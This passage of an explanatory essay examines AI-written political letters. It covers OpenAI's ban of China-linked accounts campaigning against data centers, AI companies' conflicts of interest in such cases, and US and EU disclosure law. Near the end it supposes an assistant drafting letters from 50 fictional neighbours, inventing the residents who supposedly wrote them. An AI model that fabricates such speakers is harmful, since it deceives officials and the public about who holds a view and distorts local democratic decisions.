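OpenAI needs data centers, and it also decides which opponents of data centers may use ChatGPT. When it banned the China-linked accounts in June 2026, it described AI infrastructure as "a foundation of US technological leadership". OpenAI also had a business interest in the investigation, because it linked the second group of accounts to a network that was probably attacking the company by claiming that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI called that claim entirely false.

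There is no sign that OpenAI made up the case or punished honest opponents. The operators' own prompts and work report were strong evidence, and OpenAI called the American debate legitimate.

Bias could still enter through the choice of what to investigate and publish. A developer could cite OpenAI's report at a county hearing to suggest that opposition to data centers comes from China, even though the operation reached almost nobody. If OpenAI put less effort into finding covert campaigns in favour of data centers, its published cases would mislead people even if each was accurate. Anthropic has a similar conflict of interest, because it too depends on data centers.

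A company could let outside researchers examine the evidence in any case that touches its own interests, or pass the case to a competitor. It could also test its models on its own business, for example by requesting letters for and against one of its planned data centers or a bill to regulate AI. The usual tests of left-right balance may miss bias toward the company, because opponents of data centers come from both parties.

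### Whether more speech is enough

In 1927 Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that the remedy for harmful speech is "more speech, not enforced silence". Applied to the 50 letters, his argument means the assistant should write for anyone who asks, and the developer should answer.

AI has strengthened this argument in one way, because the developer, the residents and the county can all get a competent reply drafted in minutes. If the letters claim that the data center would drain the wells, the developer can commission a groundwater study and publish it. In a dispute over facts or values, a reply is usually a better remedy than a refusal, and an AI company that refused to write one side's case would weaken that remedy when it should encourage it.

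Brandeis, however, was writing about cases where there was time to expose the falsehood through discussion. A board that receives the letters on Monday and votes on Tuesday has little time. More importantly, the board can't learn from a groundwater study how many residents care about their wells. Another 50 letters in favour would not help either. The developer would have to prove that the invented residents don't exist, which it can rarely do without knocking on 50 doors.

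Replies therefore do little about fake speakers, though they work well against bad arguments. Disclosure can do more about fake speakers because it gives readers the information they need to judge a message and leaves them free to read it.

### How the law uses disclosure

Democratic governments have mostly taken this approach, although the details vary. The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* ranks the United States first and the European Union second among six jurisdictions for protecting speech about and by generative AI. Both jurisdictions require some political speakers to identify themselves.

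US federal law requires political committees to include a disclaimer in their public advertising saying who paid for it. The same rule applies to anyone else who pays for an advertisement urging people to vote for or against a federal candidate. Since 2023 the FEC's rules have explicitly covered advertisements placed for a fee on other people's websites and apps. A volunteer's unpaid post generally needs no disclaimer. Citizens United v. FEC (2010) freed corporations to spend on elections, but eight of the nine justices also voted to uphold disclaimer and disclosure rules.

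None of this covers a letter about rezoning, and lobbying law has a gap too. In United States v. Harriss (1954), the Supreme Court upheld a disclosure law for lobbyists and read it to include pressure on Congress through "an artificially stimulated letter campaign". The federal law that replaced it in 1995 focuses on direct contact with officials, so it doesn't require a company to report what it spends on stirring up letters from the public. Some states require more disclosure, but the consultancy may still violate Anthropic's rules without breaking any law.

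The foreign operator faces a different law, the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938. With some exceptions, it requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government or other foreign principal to register and label their material. In Meese v. Keene (1987), the Supreme Court upheld the law's use of the term "political propaganda" for three Canadian films about nuclear war and acid rain. A California state senator who wanted to show the films had challenged the term because he feared it would damage his reputation. The majority reasoned that the law did not stop anyone from showing the films or explaining the label.

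Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the opinions in both Meese v. Keene (1987) and McIntyre (1995). The two are compatible if a foreign government's agent has a weaker claim to secrecy than a private individual. But Keene, a state senator, had a reasonable objection to the label "political propaganda", which Congress later replaced with "informational materials".

The Foreign Agents Registration Act can do little about an operator who never enters the United States. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under it only for conduct resembling traditional espionage. An American consultancy secretly working for a foreign government would still have to register, though it may now have less reason to fear prosecution.

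Bans on deceptive content have done worse in court than disclosure rules. In 2024 California passed two laws against deceptive AI-made or altered media about elections, one aimed at people who distributed it and the other at large platforms. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged both in Kohls v. Bonta. In August 2025 a federal district judge struck down the law on distributors under the First Amendment and the law on platforms because it conflicted with the federal statute that shields them from liability for users' posts.

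Disclosure was not an automatic defence in that case. California had allowed labelled parody, but the required text was so large that it would have filled Kohls's screen, and a label bigger than the message can suppress speech. The state laws also targeted images, video and sound, so they would not have covered the 50 letters.

The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, goes further than US law. Political advertisements must carry a label naming the sponsor, with a link to details such as how much the sponsor paid and whether the ad targeted particular groups. The regulation covers messages meant to influence local rule-making as well as elections, so it could apply to a paid campaign about a European data center. It exempts opinions people express in a personal capacity, which protects someone like McIntyre.

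Google and Meta ended political advertising in the EU, saying its political advertising rules were too difficult to comply with. That hurts small campaigns that relied on cheap online ads. Disclosure rules can therefore reduce speech even when they forbid very little of it.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. Those who publish AI-written text to inform people about matters of public interest must also say that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the starting date, though the European Commission had proposed giving systems already on the market longer to add the marks.

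A label saying "written with AI" would give the county board little of the information it needs. The organiser's neighbours could sign AI-drafted letters they had read and corrected, and the exemption would probably apply. The consultancy's signers could do the same, and nobody would learn about the client. The label might even lead the board to dismiss honest letters from people who find writing hard.

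Most of these laws put the duty on whoever pays for or publishes a message, since that person knows the facts. Ohio's law went further and forbade anyone to print an unsigned campaign leaflet, so the shop that copied McIntyre's leaflets had technically broken it too. An assistant resembles that printer when it drafts a letter for an unnamed resident, and requiring it to investigate every user would be unreasonable. The comparison fails when a user asks for letters from 50 fictional neighbours, because the assistant would be inventing the parents and taxpayers who supposedly wrote them, which a printer does not do. Disclosure would not make those letters legitimate, since an accurate label would have to state that the neighbours do not exist.
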